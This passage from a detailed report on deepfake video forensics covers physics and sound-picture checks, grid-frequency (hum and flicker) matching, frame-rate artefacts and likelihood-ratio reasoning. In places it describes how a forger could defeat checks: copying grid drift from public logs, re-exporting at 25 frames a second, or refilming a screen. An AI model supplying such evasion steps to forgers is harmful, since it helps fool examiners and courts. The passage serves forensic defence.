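where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. The ball loses energy at every bounce, so the gaps between impacts should shrink. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOT*, show a generated clip where the gaps instead grow from 533 to 631 milliseconds. By the formula, the ball would have bounced 35 centimetres high and later 49, with nobody touching it.

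### Sound generated together with the picture

Earlier systems made a silent video, then used a second model to add sound. *Beyond Time Shifts* (2026) describes the move to generating both together with linked networks like those in LTX-2. OpenAI and Google have disclosed little about how Sora 2 and Veo 3 work. Newer products include Wan 3.0, which makes clips of up to 30 seconds with sound, and Gemini Omni Flash, which lets users edit a video by conversation, according to *OmniVChat* (2026). *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026) notes that developers can extend models that generate video and sound together to copy a voice from a sample.

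Peng and colleagues tested whether a poor match between sound and picture still indicates a fake. They used an existing network to measure how similar the two were in content. This measure had an AUC of 0.82 on FakeAVCeleb, an older collection of face and voice fakes. Its AUC was 0.40 on MVAD, a newer collection with all kinds of scenes, because the fake soundtracks there matched their pictures better than the real ones did.

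This makes sense, since people put songs over holiday videos or talk from behind the camera, while a generator makes the sound to fit the scene. The choice of real clips may have exaggerated the effect. *MVAD* (Hu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that 20,000 of the collection's 61,000 real clips come from HarmonySet, which other researchers built to study music in videos. Even so, anyone who treats a poor match as proof of a fake will wrongly flag real videos that have added music.

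Trained detectors that compare sound and picture also did poorly. Hu and colleagues trained three of them on Sora 2 clips and tested them on clips from Kling 3.0, Vidu Q2 and Seedance 2.0. The best, LipFD, was right 66% of the time on average, and the other two 45% and 32%. All three came from research on faked faces, so a detector designed for general scenes might do better. Peng and colleagues' detector, which won a 2026 challenge on detecting generated audio and video, judges the sound and picture separately and uses whichever seems more suspicious.

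Joint generation has largely solved timing, at least in the leading commercial systems. *PhyAVBench* (Xie, Lei and colleagues, 2025) used a standard measure on which 0 means no delay between sound and picture. Veo 3.1 scored 0.016, Sora 2 scored 0.037 and LTX scored 0.25. These scores need some caution, because *What Do Audio-Visual Synchronization Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) points out that researchers had never tested the usual measures together for reliability. Some developers also train generators to improve such scores, which could make the sound of a distant hammer blow arrive sooner than it would in reality.

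The generators did worse when Xie and colleagues changed one physical detail, such as knocking on metal instead of wood. Their score measures how closely the change in the generated sound matches the change in real recordings. A perfect match scores 1.0, and a change unrelated to the real one scores about 0.25. Sora 2 scored 0.45, the highest of the systems that generate video and sound from text. All the systems did poorly at reproducing how sound travels through a space.

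Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Joint Audio-Video Generation Models Understand Physics?*, asked people to judge this more directly. Three raters watched each clip and answered questions written for that scene. In one Veo clip, a small dog had the deep bark of a large one. In a Kling clip, a speaker went underwater but could still be understood almost perfectly. The middle column of the table covers 268 scenes. The last column covers the 36 scenes where the surroundings changed, for example when somebody walked indoors, and counts only clips that passed every physical check.

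| Generator | Sound and picture agreed physically | Passed every check when surroundings changed |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 75% | 72% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 56% | 25% |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 42% | 14% |
| LTX-2.3 | 24% | 11% |

An examiner cannot use these failure rates as detection rates. Cui and colleagues chose scenes to test physics and did not have the raters judge real recordings, so nobody knows how often the raters would have faulted genuine sound.

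Zheng, Zhao and colleagues tested their system, PIVOT, on real recordings as well as generated ones. They filmed or collected 513 clips of simple events such as bouncing balls and falling coins, then gave the first frame of each, with a description of what should happen, to the video generators Veo 3.1 Fast and Seedance 2.0. PIVOT tracks the objects, times the sounds and measures how they fade. A language model then selects the physical laws that apply and checks whether the measurements fit them. PIVOT classified 72% of the clips correctly in the test with Veo and 70% in the test with Seedance. Gemini 3.1 Pro, given the video and sound directly, classified 57% and 54% correctly.

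Results for individual types of event varied much more. PIVOT detected 13 of 22 Veo coin drops, often because the sound came before or after the visible impact. It detected only 3 of 26 Seedance coin drops and wrongly flagged 5 of 26 real ones, so it flagged real clips slightly more often than Seedance fakes. For slingshots, it detected 28 of 45 Veo clips and 10 of 45 Seedance clips, and wrongly flagged 3 of 45 real ones.

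The physical cues may not last long either. In *Seedance 2.0* (2026), ByteDance rated its own model 3.82 out of 5 for matching sounds to objects, up from 2.65 for the previous version. *BRITE* (2026) still found weak synchronisation in Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 when they were prompted for implausible scenes, but a forger has little reason to use such scenes as evidence. The older timing mismatch is therefore a poor general test for current fakes. An examiner has a better chance with a long clip that includes several measurable impacts, a known distance or a change of room, because the generator has to get each right.

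### Real sound over a false picture

A forger can get past tests for synthetic sound by using a real recording. Face-swapping software usually keeps the original soundtrack, and other programs animate a photograph so that the lips match recorded speech. In either case, the microphone traces, reverberation and mains hum may all be genuine.

For *BabelFake*, Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach (2026) recorded 496 volunteers at home in five languages and made almost 380,000 fake clips from the recordings, using 11 video methods and four voice-cloning systems. Detectors did much worse when a fake kept genuine sound. Hu and colleagues had a similar result with animated speakers. They trained six detectors on clips from one program that animates speakers and tested them on clips from three others, and none averaged more than about 54% accuracy. One detector, AVH-Align, labelled every clip fake.

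This also weakens lip movement as evidence that a video is genuine. Wyton and Rehman count only a good match as evidence, as they do with mains hum. Ignoring a poor match is sensible, because compression or a badly lit face can cause one. But animation programs are designed to produce a good match, so it is weak evidence unless the examiner has another reason to rule out such programs.

A genuine soundtrack proves that a microphone recorded those sounds, and sometimes when or on what kind of phone. It supports the picture only where the two share details that a forger would have found hard to arrange. A voice alone provides few such details. If the soundtrack also contains footsteps, a slamming door and a hammer across the street, and each sound follows the matching action in the picture by the right delay, that is much stronger evidence that the camera was there. Even then, it supports only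 the parts of the picture that show what made the sounds, so the face of the man at the door could still have been replaced.

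## Can the power grid's signature verify a recording?

An examiner can compare the mains hum in a soundtrack with a log of the grid's frequency. Mains lighting puts the same signal into the picture. Examiners have used the hum for about twenty years, mostly to check when a real recording was made. In two papers published in October 2026, Wyton and Rehman test how well the signal works when the video may be AI-generated.

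### Hum in the sound, flicker in the light

The grid's frequency follows the speed of the turbines in power stations, which slow down slightly when demand exceeds supply and speed up when it falls short. In the eastern United States, Nagothu and colleagues put the drift at up to 0.02 hertz either side of 60. Control systems keep pulling the frequency back, so a simple model of the drift is

x(next) = a · x(now) + ε

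where x is the distance from the nominal frequency, ε is a small random push and a is slightly less than 1. Hua, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reliability of Power System Frequency on Times-Stamping Digital Recordings*, used a = 0.99 with steps of one second for the grid in central China. At that value, a deviation with no new pushes would halve in about 70 seconds.

A recorder plugged into the mains picks up its frequency through the wiring. A phone running on its battery usually has to pick it up from sound, such as the hum of a refrigerator, a transformer or a lamp. In one indoor experiment, researchers found the trace in a recording made 10 metres from the source, in a different room. The hum also contains harmonics, which are whole multiples of the mains frequency. In Nagothu and colleagues' audio recordings, the signal was clearest at 300 hertz, five times the mains frequency. The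 higher harmonics are useful because many phones filter out deep bass.

Lamps flicker at twice the mains frequency. The power a lamp draws depends on the square of the voltage, which peaks on both the positive and the negative half of each cycle:

cos²(2πft) = ½ + ½ cos(2π · 2f · t)

A lamp flickers at twice the mains frequency, which is 100 times a second on a 50 hertz grid and 120 times on a 60 hertz grid. If the mains rises to 50.01 hertz, the flicker rises to 100.02 hertz. Incandescent lamps flicker only slightly because the filament barely cools between peaks in the current, and the electronics in some LED lamps smooth the flicker out.

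### Reading the flicker row by row

At 30 frames a second, a phone takes too few pictures to follow a light that flashes 100 times a second. If software keeps only the average brightness of each frame, the flicker looks like a slow pulse at 10 hertz, because 100 is 10 more than three times 30. American lights flash 120 times a second, exactly four times the frame rate, so their flicker disappears from the averages.

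A rolling shutter gets round this problem because each row of the picture records the light at its own moment. Wyton and Rehman give the time of each row as

t = n/fps + r · T/H

where n is the frame number, fps the frame rate, r the row number, T the time the sensor takes to read all its rows, and H the number of rows. Suppose a phone records 1,080 rows at 30 frames a second and takes 20 milliseconds to read them. Counting from zero, it recorded row 540 of frame 3 at 3/30 + 540 × 0.020/1,080 = 0.110 seconds. A 100 hertz flicker completes a cycle in 10 milliseconds, while the sensor reads 540 rows, so each frame contains two faint bright bands and two dark ones.

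To extract the frequency, the software averages the brightness of each row and subtracts that row's average over the whole clip, which removes the static scene. It then places the rows at the times the formula gives and fills the pauses between frames with zeros. The phone in the example pauses for about 13 milliseconds, or 40% of each frame's cycle. Vatansever and colleagues found that if software ignores a pause of that length and joins the rows, the strongest trace of a 100 hertz flicker appears at 70 hertz.

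Next, a filter keeps only a narrow band around 100 or 120 hertz, and a Fourier transform finds the strongest frequency in each stretch of video. A 20-second stretch gives a reading every 0.05 hertz, which is too coarse for such a small drift. The software therefore fits a parabola through the strongest reading, β, and its neighbours below and above, α and γ:

δ = ½ (α − γ) / (α − 2β + γ)

If the three strengths are 6, 10 and 8, δ is about 0.17, so the true peak lies about 0.17 of a step above the strongest reading. If that reading is at 100 hertz, the flicker is at about 100.008 hertz and the mains at about 50.004. Repeating the calculation every second, on overlapping stretches of the recording, gives a curve of how the frequency drifts. The curves that Wyton and Rehman extracted from suitable test videos had an average correlation of 0.98 with simultaneous recordings of the mains. The same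 steps work for sound, except that the row timing isn't needed.

### Comparing the curve with a grid log

The examiner compares the curve x with the log r by calculating their normalised correlation:

R(τ) = Σ (x(t) − x̄)(r(t+τ) − r̄) / √[Σ (x(t) − x̄)² · Σ (r(t+τ) − r̄)²]

Here τ is the position in the log, and x̄ and r̄ are the averages of the two stretches. A value of 1 means the curves have the same shape, and 0 means they are unrelated. Subtracting the averages matters because a phone's clock may run slightly fast or slow, which shifts every measured frequency by nearly the same amount.

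Suppose four readings from a recording lie +3, +1, −1 and −3 thousandths of a hertz from their average, and the log at the right time shows +4, 0, 0 and −4. The correlation is 24 divided by √(20 × 32), or 0.95. If the log at some other time shows a steady fall of +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, the correlation there is exactly 1. The wrong time matches better because a recording this short contains only a slope.

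To verify a claimed time, an examiner calculates R for that position in the log, perhaps allowing a few seconds for a badly set clock. If nobody knows when the recording was made, the examiner calculates R at every position in the log and looks for the highest value. This search is much harder because every extra position is another chance of an accidental match.

### How long a recording has to be

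Hua and colleagues tested how often a search finds the right place in a grid log. They cut pieces from a log of the central Chinese grid, added noise, and searched for each piece in logs of different lengths. In the results below, the noise was about 300 times as powerful as the hum.

| Length of recording | Length of log searched | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 70% |
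| 30 seconds | 50 minutes | 20% |
| 1 minute | 1 hour | 50% |
| 8 minutes | 5.6 days | 100% |
| 32 minutes | 23 days | 100% |

Five-minute recordings reached about 90%. Hua and colleagues conclude that recordings should preferably be longer than five minutes, and that one longer than ten minutes will very probably match correctly even in a log over 1,000 times as long. Recordings under one minute need a very clean signal and an extremely narrow range of possible times. Real recordings could do worse, because the test recordings were taken from the log itself and had never been through a microphone or a codec.

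Short clips are hard to match because the grid's frequency changes slowly. In central China, the drift contained almost nothing faster than one full swing every 20 seconds, so a ten-second clip captures at most half a swing. Measuring the frequency more often doesn't help. Hua and colleagues found that one reading every one to five seconds was enough, and that ten readings a second could make the match worse.

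Even a long recording can match many parts of the log moderately well. Hua and colleagues compared noise-free ten-minute pieces with a week of the log and found about 1,000 positions with a correlation of at least 0.8 and about 30 with at least 0.99. Some of these were probably the right stretch shifted by a few seconds. A week contains about 605,000 one-second positions, so roughly one in 600 would reach 0.8. A correlation of 0.8 is therefore a fairly good result when checking a single claimed time, but it is nearly useless for finding when in a week a recording was made.

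Many disputed videos are far too short for a search. A fight filmed on a phone may last 20 seconds, and clips generated by MAGI-2 last 30. At those lengths, even checking one claimed time gives only weak evidence, because many other moments would fit about as well.

### From audio tapes to video calls

The method began with audio recordings. In 2003 the Institute of Forensic Research in Kraków received a 55-minute recording of a conversation between two businessmen. The date stored in the recorder differed by almost 196 days from the date witnesses gave. The hum in the recording matched the grid operator's records for the witnesses' date, so the recorder's clock was wrong. *Digital audio recording analysis* (Grigoras, 2005) gave the method its usual name, the ENF criterion. Grigoras, who worked as a forensic expert for the Romanian Ministry of Justice, later compared measurements from three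 Romanian cities to check that the frequency drift was the same across the grid.

In *“Seeing” ENF*, Garg, Varna and Wu (2011) extended the method to video, using light sensors and video cameras to show that the nearly invisible flicker of fluorescent lamps follows the drift in the grid's frequency. They first took one brightness value per frame, but their group at Maryland soon began measuring the rows of each rolling-shutter frame separately.

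By 2022, researchers had proposed the mains trace as a defence against deepfakes. In the video-call system DeFakePro, participants' devices agree on a shared mains trace, and Nagothu and colleagues treated a stream as authentic if its correlation with that trace was 0.8 or more. The software repeats the comparison during the call, moving forward five seconds at a time, so it can also show roughly where a fake passage begins. For a call with 50 participants, agreeing on the trace took about half a second on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer.

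The system had an AUC of 0.95 or 0.96, depending on the resolution, on ten five-minute videos made with face-swapping software. A detector that looked for unnatural patterns in the frames scored between 0.94 and 0.98, so the mains trace was about as accurate, and it was faster to check. The test was small, however, and included only one kind of software and no fully generated videos.

### How the frame rate imitates the grid

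Wyton and Rehman had first hoped to expose fakes by their lack of flicker, without a log. A reading of 50 or 60 hertz might also have shown which kind of grid a real video came from. In *Frame Rate, Not the Grid*, they tested both ideas on 1,072 clips. The real clips included British parliamentary proceedings and MIT lectures, and the generated ones came from six systems, including Sora, Kling and Veo 3.

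A line in the flicker band was measurable in 804 clips. Its strength separated real from generated video no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.509 (0.469 to 0.549 allowing for sampling error).

The lines in the generated clips came from the frame rate. Overall brightness can change slightly from one frame to the next, for example because of automatic exposure or the way a codec alternates frame types. Once the software has put all the rows in order, these changes produce lines at every multiple of the frame rate. At the usual frame rates, one of these lines falls exactly where the software looks for lamp flicker.

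| Frame rate | Multiple in the flicker band | Apparent mains frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 5 × 24 = 120 Hz | 60 Hz |
| 25 | 4 × 25 = 100 Hz | 50 Hz |
| 30 | 4 × 30 = 120 Hz | 60 Hz |
| 50 | 2 × 50 = 100 Hz | 50 Hz |
| 27 | none | no false reading |

The generated clips followed this pattern closely. All 100 clips from StepVideo, which runs at 25 frames a second, gave a reading of 50 hertz. Kling, HunyuanVideo and Veo 3 run at 24 frames a second and Sora at 30, and at least 95% of the clips from each gave a reading of 60 hertz. In a closer analysis of 346 real and generated clips at the common frame rates, the frame rate predicted the reading every time.

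Wyton and Rehman also tested the software on artificial clips for which they knew the true answer. It confidently reported a grid at every common frame rate even when the clips had no mains flicker. When they added flicker, it usually gave the right answer at all frame rates. False readings seem to appear mainly when the real flicker is missing or very faint, as it often is in compressed video. A 60 hertz reading from a clip supposedly filmed in London at 30 frames a second is therefore almost no evidence of where it was filmed. Wyton and Rehman recommend reporting such readings only alongside the frame rate.

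Wyton and Rehman also trained a detector to recognise the false lines. It checks several harmonics, because a lamp's flicker should appear in all of them and a single line from the frame rate should not. An older version accepted all 40 artificial examples as genuine, while the new one rejected all 40 without rejecting any genuine clip. But the researchers say that separating a faint real flicker from a false line in a single real clip still requires an outside reference.

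Some frame rates also make matching harder. A European camera at 25 frames a second has one of its own lines at 100 hertz, the same frequency as the lamp's flicker. An American phone at 30 frames a second has the same problem at 120 hertz. A European phone at 30 frames a second is a better source because the lamp still flickers at 100 hertz, while the phone's nearest lines are at 90 and 120. The overlap at 100 hertz may help explain a result in *Requirements for extracting ENF data to correctly timestamp a video*, by den Otter and Ouddeken, two Amsterdam students supervised by Geradts. They filmed a white wall under a fluorescent lamp, mostly with a camera at 25 frames a second, and could not conclusively extract the mains trace. They mainly blamed a lack of time, and thought that earlier papers had described the procedure too vaguely.

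### What a log adds

The line produced by a frame rate stays at almost the same frequency, while the real grid's frequency drifts, so comparing the recording with a log of the grid should reveal the difference. In Wyton and Rehman's other paper, results are much better with a log than with flicker alone.

They started with audio recordings that Hua had published together with a 24-hour log. The ordinary Fourier method gave a usable trace for only 10% of the recordings. Tracking the phase of the hum, which shows how many cycles it completes each second, including fractions of a cycle, raised this to 38%. On the recordings with a usable trace, the match with the log separated true times from false ones, and from recordings without any hum, with an AUC of 1.0. When nobody supplied a time, a search of the log found it to within about a second.

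Over all 40 recordings in the claimed-time test, however, the AUC was 0.774. If the 38% refers to the same 40 recordings, the perfect score comes from about 15 of them. That score may also be partly circular. Wyton and Rehman illustrate the coverage with each recording's match to the true log, and if they also used that match to decide which traces were usable, they had already picked the recordings that would do well. An examiner who doesn't know the true time can't choose recordings that way, so 0.774 is the safer guide to how the method would do on a new recording.

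A second test used 91 genuine recordings from another collection. When Wyton and Rehman gave the software the correct grid for each one, it flagged none as inconsistent. With 91 recordings, a true error rate of up to about 3% could still produce this result by chance. The check also treats a missing trace as no evidence, so it can be expected to flag few recordings. The result is reassuring for honest witnesses, but it doesn't show how many fakes the check would catch.

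There is very little direct evidence about AI video. Wyton and Rehman tested two AI recreations of a real scene from a place with a 50 hertz grid. Both flickered at 60 hertz, which they took as a sign that the recreations did not carry the grid signal from the scene. But their companion paper shows that a clip at 24 or 30 frames a second will usually give 60 hertz whatever it depicts. A forger could probably get the expected 50 hertz by exporting the clip at 25 frames a second. A better test would compare hundreds of generated clips with the drift in the grid's frequency log at the times they were supposedly recorded. The clips would need to be several minutes long for the results to be informative.

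Wyton and Rehman also trained a small neural network to judge whether a trace drifts naturally, without comparing it to a log. It accepted 93% of real audio recordings and all the real videos held out from training. However, they had only nine suitable videos for training and testing combined, so the perfect result is based on very few videos. All the inconsistent traces in this part of the work were artificial. Natural-looking drift is also easy to fake, since the one-line model near the start of this section can generate any amount of it.

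### Checking the sound against the picture

An examiner without a log can still compare the hum in the sound with the flicker in the picture. If a phone recorded both at once, they should drift together. In *Exploring ENF for Information Forensics*, Hajj-Ahmad, Garg and colleagues proposed using this comparison to check whether somebody had added the soundtrack later. For one real scene, Wyton and Rehman measured a correlation of 0.80 between the hum and the flicker.

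Comparing the electrical hum in the sound with the flicker in the picture could help expose fakes that combine a genuine soundtrack with a generated picture. Tests for synthetic speech miss these fakes. The sound would contain a real hum, while any flicker in the picture would follow the frame rate rather than the grid. A mismatch in a long, well-lit indoor video would be suspicious. But if the picture has no usable flicker, which is common in genuine videos too, the examiner has nothing to compare.

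Agreement between the hum and flicker shows that the sound and picture probably come from the same recording, but not when or where it was made. The 0.80 is also weaker evidence than it may appear, because unrelated stretches of the same grid's drift can reach that level. An examiner can't say how strong the evidence is until researchers measure how often the hum and flicker of mismatched videos agree this closely.

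### Faint traces and missing logs

Vatansever and colleagues tested how well the flicker survives compression, using 12 videos of a wall under LED, halogen and compact fluorescent lamps. They found the right recording time for all 12 originals. They then made 48 copies by compressing the videos at three settings and uploading them to YouTube. Their best method returned the right time for 34 copies, a wrong time for one and no time for the other 13. An earlier method, which used only the 100-hertz flicker, returned the right time for 22.

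For moving scenes filmed indoors and outdoors from a fixed position, the best method was right on 20 of 24 videos, wrong on two and undecided on two. These results are better than one might expect for scenes with people or traffic, but many disputed videos come from handheld phones. When the camera moves, the software has to work out how the scene shifted before it can isolate the flicker. Moving a microphone also changes the pitch of the hum slightly, through the Doppler effect. Den Otter and Ouddeken suggest at least 240 seconds of footage in which a lamp or lit surface stays visible, preferably from a fixed camera.

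Street lamps can provide flicker outdoors at night, but a dark picture contains more sensor noise. Nagothu and colleagues improved weak traces by filtering out noise before measuring the frequency, which worked even when the noise was 100 times as powerful as the signal. The calculation time rises steeply with the length of the recording, which is a drawback because long recordings give the best matches.

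Examiners also need a grid log from the time of the recording, and public logs cover only some grids. Den Otter and Ouddeken used historical data from the British grid operator. In North America, the University of Tennessee runs a network of sensors with GPS clocks. Hua and colleagues made their own log in China with a small transformer and a computer.

Korean researchers have extracted the mains frequency from the sound of public webcams and live streams. An archived broadcast from the same evening and the same grid might similarly fill some gaps in old logs, if its start time is certain. Investigators would first have to check the broadcast for gaps and delays.

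### Face swaps and borrowed drift

Wyton and Rehman accept that a face swap can leave the mains trace in place. The swap may change very little of the frame. If the swapped face is 300 pixels wide in a frame 1,920 pixels wide, about 84% of each row that crosses it still shows the original wall and furniture, with the lamp's real flicker.

In Nagothu and colleagues' 2022 experiments, however, the match with the grid fell throughout a face-swapped video, because the software had altered the background as well as the face. Both accounts could be right for different software. A program that rebuilds the entire frame may damage the flicker, while one that pastes a new face onto the original pixels may leave it intact. An examiner could also measure only the wall, which would give a better match but no information about the face.

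Wyton and Rehman did not study whether a forger could copy the correct drift from a log, but their training method shows that this is feasible. To make enough training examples, they added artificial hum to clean speech and replaced the flicker in real videos with a new one, timed row by row with the formula above. Half the examples they labelled genuine had an added trace of this kind, so they taught the network to accept realistic forgeries of the signal. A forger would only need to replace the artificial drift with figures from a public log.

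More than a decade ago, University of Maryland researchers studied how forgers and examiners of audio recordings could counter each other's methods. If a forger replaces the hum at 50 hertz, an examiner can check whether the harmonics at 100 and 150 hertz still follow the original drift. The forger can then replace the harmonics too, and the examiner can look for traces of the filtering.

In a video, the examiner may also be able to check whether the flicker matches the lighting in the scene. A lamp's flicker should be strong on the surfaces it lights, weaker in shadow, and absent from a window with daylight behind it. If the flicker bands are as strong across the window as across the wall, someone may have added them with software. Researchers have not yet tested how often this check would expose a forged flicker, and it requires a video good enough to show the flicker in separate parts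 of the frame.

Submitting a file quickly gives only limited protection against borrowed drift. A forger can prepare the video in advance, record the frequency from any socket on the right grid during the claimed minutes, and add it to the video immediately afterwards. If the file reaches an independent server within seconds of the supposed event, the forger has to record and add the frequency almost live.

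## Does combining several weak signals give a strong one?

A forger can copy the grid's frequency drift from a log, or film a screen with the right phone to get a genuine sensor fingerprint. Examiners therefore try not to depend on one test. SWGDE tells them to run every applicable test and never rely on just one, because agreement between tests increases confidence in the conclusion. How much it should increase depends on whether the tests could all be wrong for the same reason.

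### Multiplying likelihood ratios

Likelihood ratios can express the strength of any finding, not only a camera match:

LR = probability of the finding if the video is genuine / probability of the finding if it is fake

A ratio above 1 supports the video, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 makes no difference. Scientific and professional organisations advise experts to present findings this way, according to *An algorithm for forensic toolmark comparisons* (2023). *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) cites 2015 guidance from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) for the same approach. The examiner estimates only the ratio. The judge or jury decides how likely the video was to be genuine before hearing the finding, and then updates the odds:

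odds after = odds before × LR

Many tests produce a score rather than a ratio. To convert a score to a ratio, a laboratory runs the test on many genuine and fake items and compares how often each group gets that score. If 6% of genuine videos and 2% of fakes score about the same as the disputed one, the ratio is 3. Ferrara, Haraksim and Beslay (2021), in *Performance Evaluation of Source Camera Attribution by Using Likelihood Ratio Methods*, applied this kind of analysis to camera-match scores, which they consider hard to interpret on their own. *Score-based Likelihood Ratios for Deepfake Image Evidence* does the same for deepfake images, because a fixed threshold doesn't show how strong the evidence is.

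Take an invented case. A woman says she filmed a man threatening her in an office one evening, and the man says the video is AI-generated. An examiner has her phone and a log of the grid, and makes three findings:

| Finding | Probability if genuine | Probability if fake | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor fingerprint matches her phone | 80% | 4% | 20 |
| The hum matches the grid log at the claimed time | 50% | 10% | 5 |
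| The file structure fits her phone | 90% | 30% | 3 |

If the findings are independent, the examiner can multiply the ratios to get 300, so three findings that would each leave room for doubt are strong evidence together. All three would occur together in 36% of genuine videos and 0.12% of fakes. A juror who began with even odds should now be 99.7% sure that the video is genuine, and one who began by thinking it 99 times as likely to be fake should be about 75% sure.

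### Findings with a common cause

Multiplying the ratios assumes that a fake that passes the camera test is no more likely than any other fake to pass the other two. That assumption would be wrong if the woman had generated the video and then used her phone to film it from a screen.

Suppose most of the 4% of fakes that match the phone come from filming a screen. The phone writes those files itself, so 90% of them have the right structure, the same as genuine recordings. Once the examiner knows the fingerprint matches, the structure adds nothing, because its ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.9, or 1. If these forgers also filmed the screen at the claimed time in a room with mains lighting, the grid match adds nothing either. The three findings then have a combined ratio of 20 instead of 300. For the juror who began with even odds, the chance that the video is fake is 1 in 21, not 1 in 301.

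The general rule is to value each finding in light of the ones already counted:

LR(A, B, C) = LR(A) × LR(B given A) × LR(C given A and B)

Dependence can also make the evidence stronger. A forger who adds a copied fingerprint with software has to save the file again, which usually changes its structure. If only 10% of the fakes that match the phone have the right structure, that finding is worth 9 instead of 3, and the total rises to 900. To choose between 20, 300 and 900, the examiner has to consider how somebody could have made the fake.

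Ordinary sharing can link findings too. Suppose a messaging app has re-encoded 40% of genuine videos and 80% of fakes, and that re-encoding always erases the sensor fingerprint and leaves signs of a second compression. The examiner finds no fingerprint, which is true of 40% of genuine videos and all fakes, so the ratio is 0.4. The examiner also finds signs of a second compression, which are present in 40% of genuine videos and 80% of fakes, so the ratio is 0.5. Multiplying the two ratios gives 0.2, or five to one against the video, but this counts the re-encoding twice. In genuine videos the two findings always occur together, so the correct ratio for the pair is 0.5, or two to one against the video.

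In mathematical terms, the two findings may be independent once the examiner knows the file's history, q, but not before:

P(A and B) = Σ P(A given q) · P(B given q) · P(q)

The examiner sums over every possible history, once for genuine videos and once for fake ones. *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) uses the same reasoning for two profiles that share an unknown factor. Learning one profile changes the estimate of that factor, and therefore the probability of the other profile.

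Liu and colleagues compared a real frame with a generated version of it before and after 20 rounds of simulated reposting, which re-encoded the footage. Before reposting, a map of the generated frame's noise had scattered marks across smooth areas such as sky and smoke. Afterward, the marks were gone, and both frames had similar traces of the codec's blocks. Reposting largely determines the results of both a noise test and a compression test on such a file.

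*Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) reports that some forensic scientists suggest using Bayesian networks for cases with several pieces of evidence and several experts. A Bayesian network is a diagram that links each finding to its possible causes, with a probability for each link. In the invented case, "filmed from a screen" would have arrows to the fingerprint, the file structure and the hum, so the software would not treat the three results as independent evidence. The examiner still has to supply the probabilities, and nobody has good figures for how often forgers film screens.

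### What a missing trace is worth

The same formula applies when an examiner looks for a trace and doesn't find it. Wyton and Rehman got a usable mains trace from 10% of genuine audio recordings with one method and 38% with another. If we assume for simplicity that fakes never contain a usable trace, the weaker method would find none in 90% of genuine recordings and all fakes, so a missing trace has a ratio of 0.9. With the better method, the ratio is 0.62. Starting from even odds, a missing trace would lower the probability that the recording is genuine to 47% with the weaker method and 38% with the better one. A method that nearly always worked on genuine recordings would lower it further.

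Wyton and Rehman's system ignores missing traces, which is equivalent to giving each one a ratio of exactly 1. This loses a little information but prevents a serious mistake. Suppose an examiner looks for five traces, finds none, and gives each absence a ratio of 0.7. The product is 0.17, or about six to one against the video. But if one upload could have erased all five traces, the correct figure might be close to 0.7.

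SWGDE's *Best Practices for Image Authentication* (2025), which also covers video, warns examiners that failing to link an image to a camera does not rule that camera out. A missing fingerprint can mean more when examiners have the phone and a file that hasn't been shared. If the phone leaves a detectable fingerprint in 98 of 100 test clips recorded in the same mode, a missing one has a likelihood ratio of about 0.02, which is strong evidence against a claim that the file is an untouched recording from that phone. Examiners shouldn't treat a trace that is present but wrong as missing. For example, a clear hum whose drift differs from the grid log is evidence against the claimed recording time.

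A system that combines detector scores can handle missing ones very badly. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a test image of a single pixel caused four of the system's five detector scores to fail. The remaining detector put the probability that the image was AI-generated at 1.9%, but the system reported 99.85%. The researchers had trained the model that combined the scores only on complete sets, and it treated missing scores as strong evidence of AI. Three of the missing scores came from versions of one detector that prepared images in the same way, so they failed together. Singh and colleagues recommend that the system give no verdict unless at least two different kinds of detector have produced a score.

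*Ensemble Deep Learning Approaches for AI-Altered Video Detection* (2026) describes a system that replaces a missing score with 0.5. When the system averages the scores, this substitute pulls the average toward 0.5. If three detectors give 0.9 and the fourth fails, the average is 0.8, whereas leaving out the failed detector would give 0.9.

### Combining detector scores

Averaging detectors' scores gives a different result from multiplying their likelihood ratios. Suppose two detectors, each starting from even odds, give a 90% probability that a video is fake. The average is 90%. If their evidence is independent, multiplying the likelihood ratios gives odds of 9 × 9, or 81 to 1, which is a probability of 98.8%. Averaging makes more sense when the detectors respond to the same flaws, and it can improve accuracy by cancelling out some of their individual errors. Some systems instead use stacking,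 which trains another model to weight the scores.

The most encouraging recent result comes from a 2025 contest. Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection*, tested detectors from 12 teams on videos from 13 generators and 21 real sources. The teams submitted their software without seeing the videos. The winning detector, from the University of Naples Federico II, combined several models and had an AUC of 0.93. It caught 84% of fakes and wrongly flagged 12% of real videos, so it was seven times as likely to flag a fake as a real video.

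On videos that the organisers had compressed, resized or otherwise processed, the winner's AUC fell to 0.82. The winner caught 66% of fakes and wrongly flagged 18% of real videos, so it was a little under 4 times as likely to flag a fake as a real video. Filming the videos from a screen lowered its AUC to 0.66. None of the detectors worked at false positive rates below 1%. The contest also didn't show how much the winner gained from combining models. The runner-up had an AUC of 0.92, and the organisers' summary of methods doesn't list it as an ensemble.

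Singh and colleagues compared a combined system with each detector in it, using still images. On 2,000 pictures of faces, the combined system had an AUC of 0.990, slightly below the 0.996 of its best single detector. When they retrained the combining model on faces from the same collection, it reached 0.9985. On 80 screenshots from elsewhere, they couldn't distinguish the performance of the original system or any of its detectors from guessing. The real and fake faces had been saved with different compression settings, so some detectors may have relied on compression instead of signs of AI. If they all did, combining them wouldn't correct the error.

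Wyton and Rehman's combined system uses more varied evidence. It combines their mains-trace tests with four other detectors, which examine faces, pulse, lip movements and metadata. They tested it on 90 clips unlike its training data, including real face swaps, and compared three ways of combining the results. Flat averaging includes every detector's result. Routing uses the mains-trace result when the trace is good, unless another detector classifies the content as fake with high confidence. The cascade follows similar rules but runs the slow pulse and lip tests only when the quicker ones are inconclusive.

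| Method | Accuracy | Genuine clips called fake | Fakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat averaging | 48% | 47% | 45% |
| Routing | 48% | 30% | 37% |
| Cascade | 52% | 37% | 45% |

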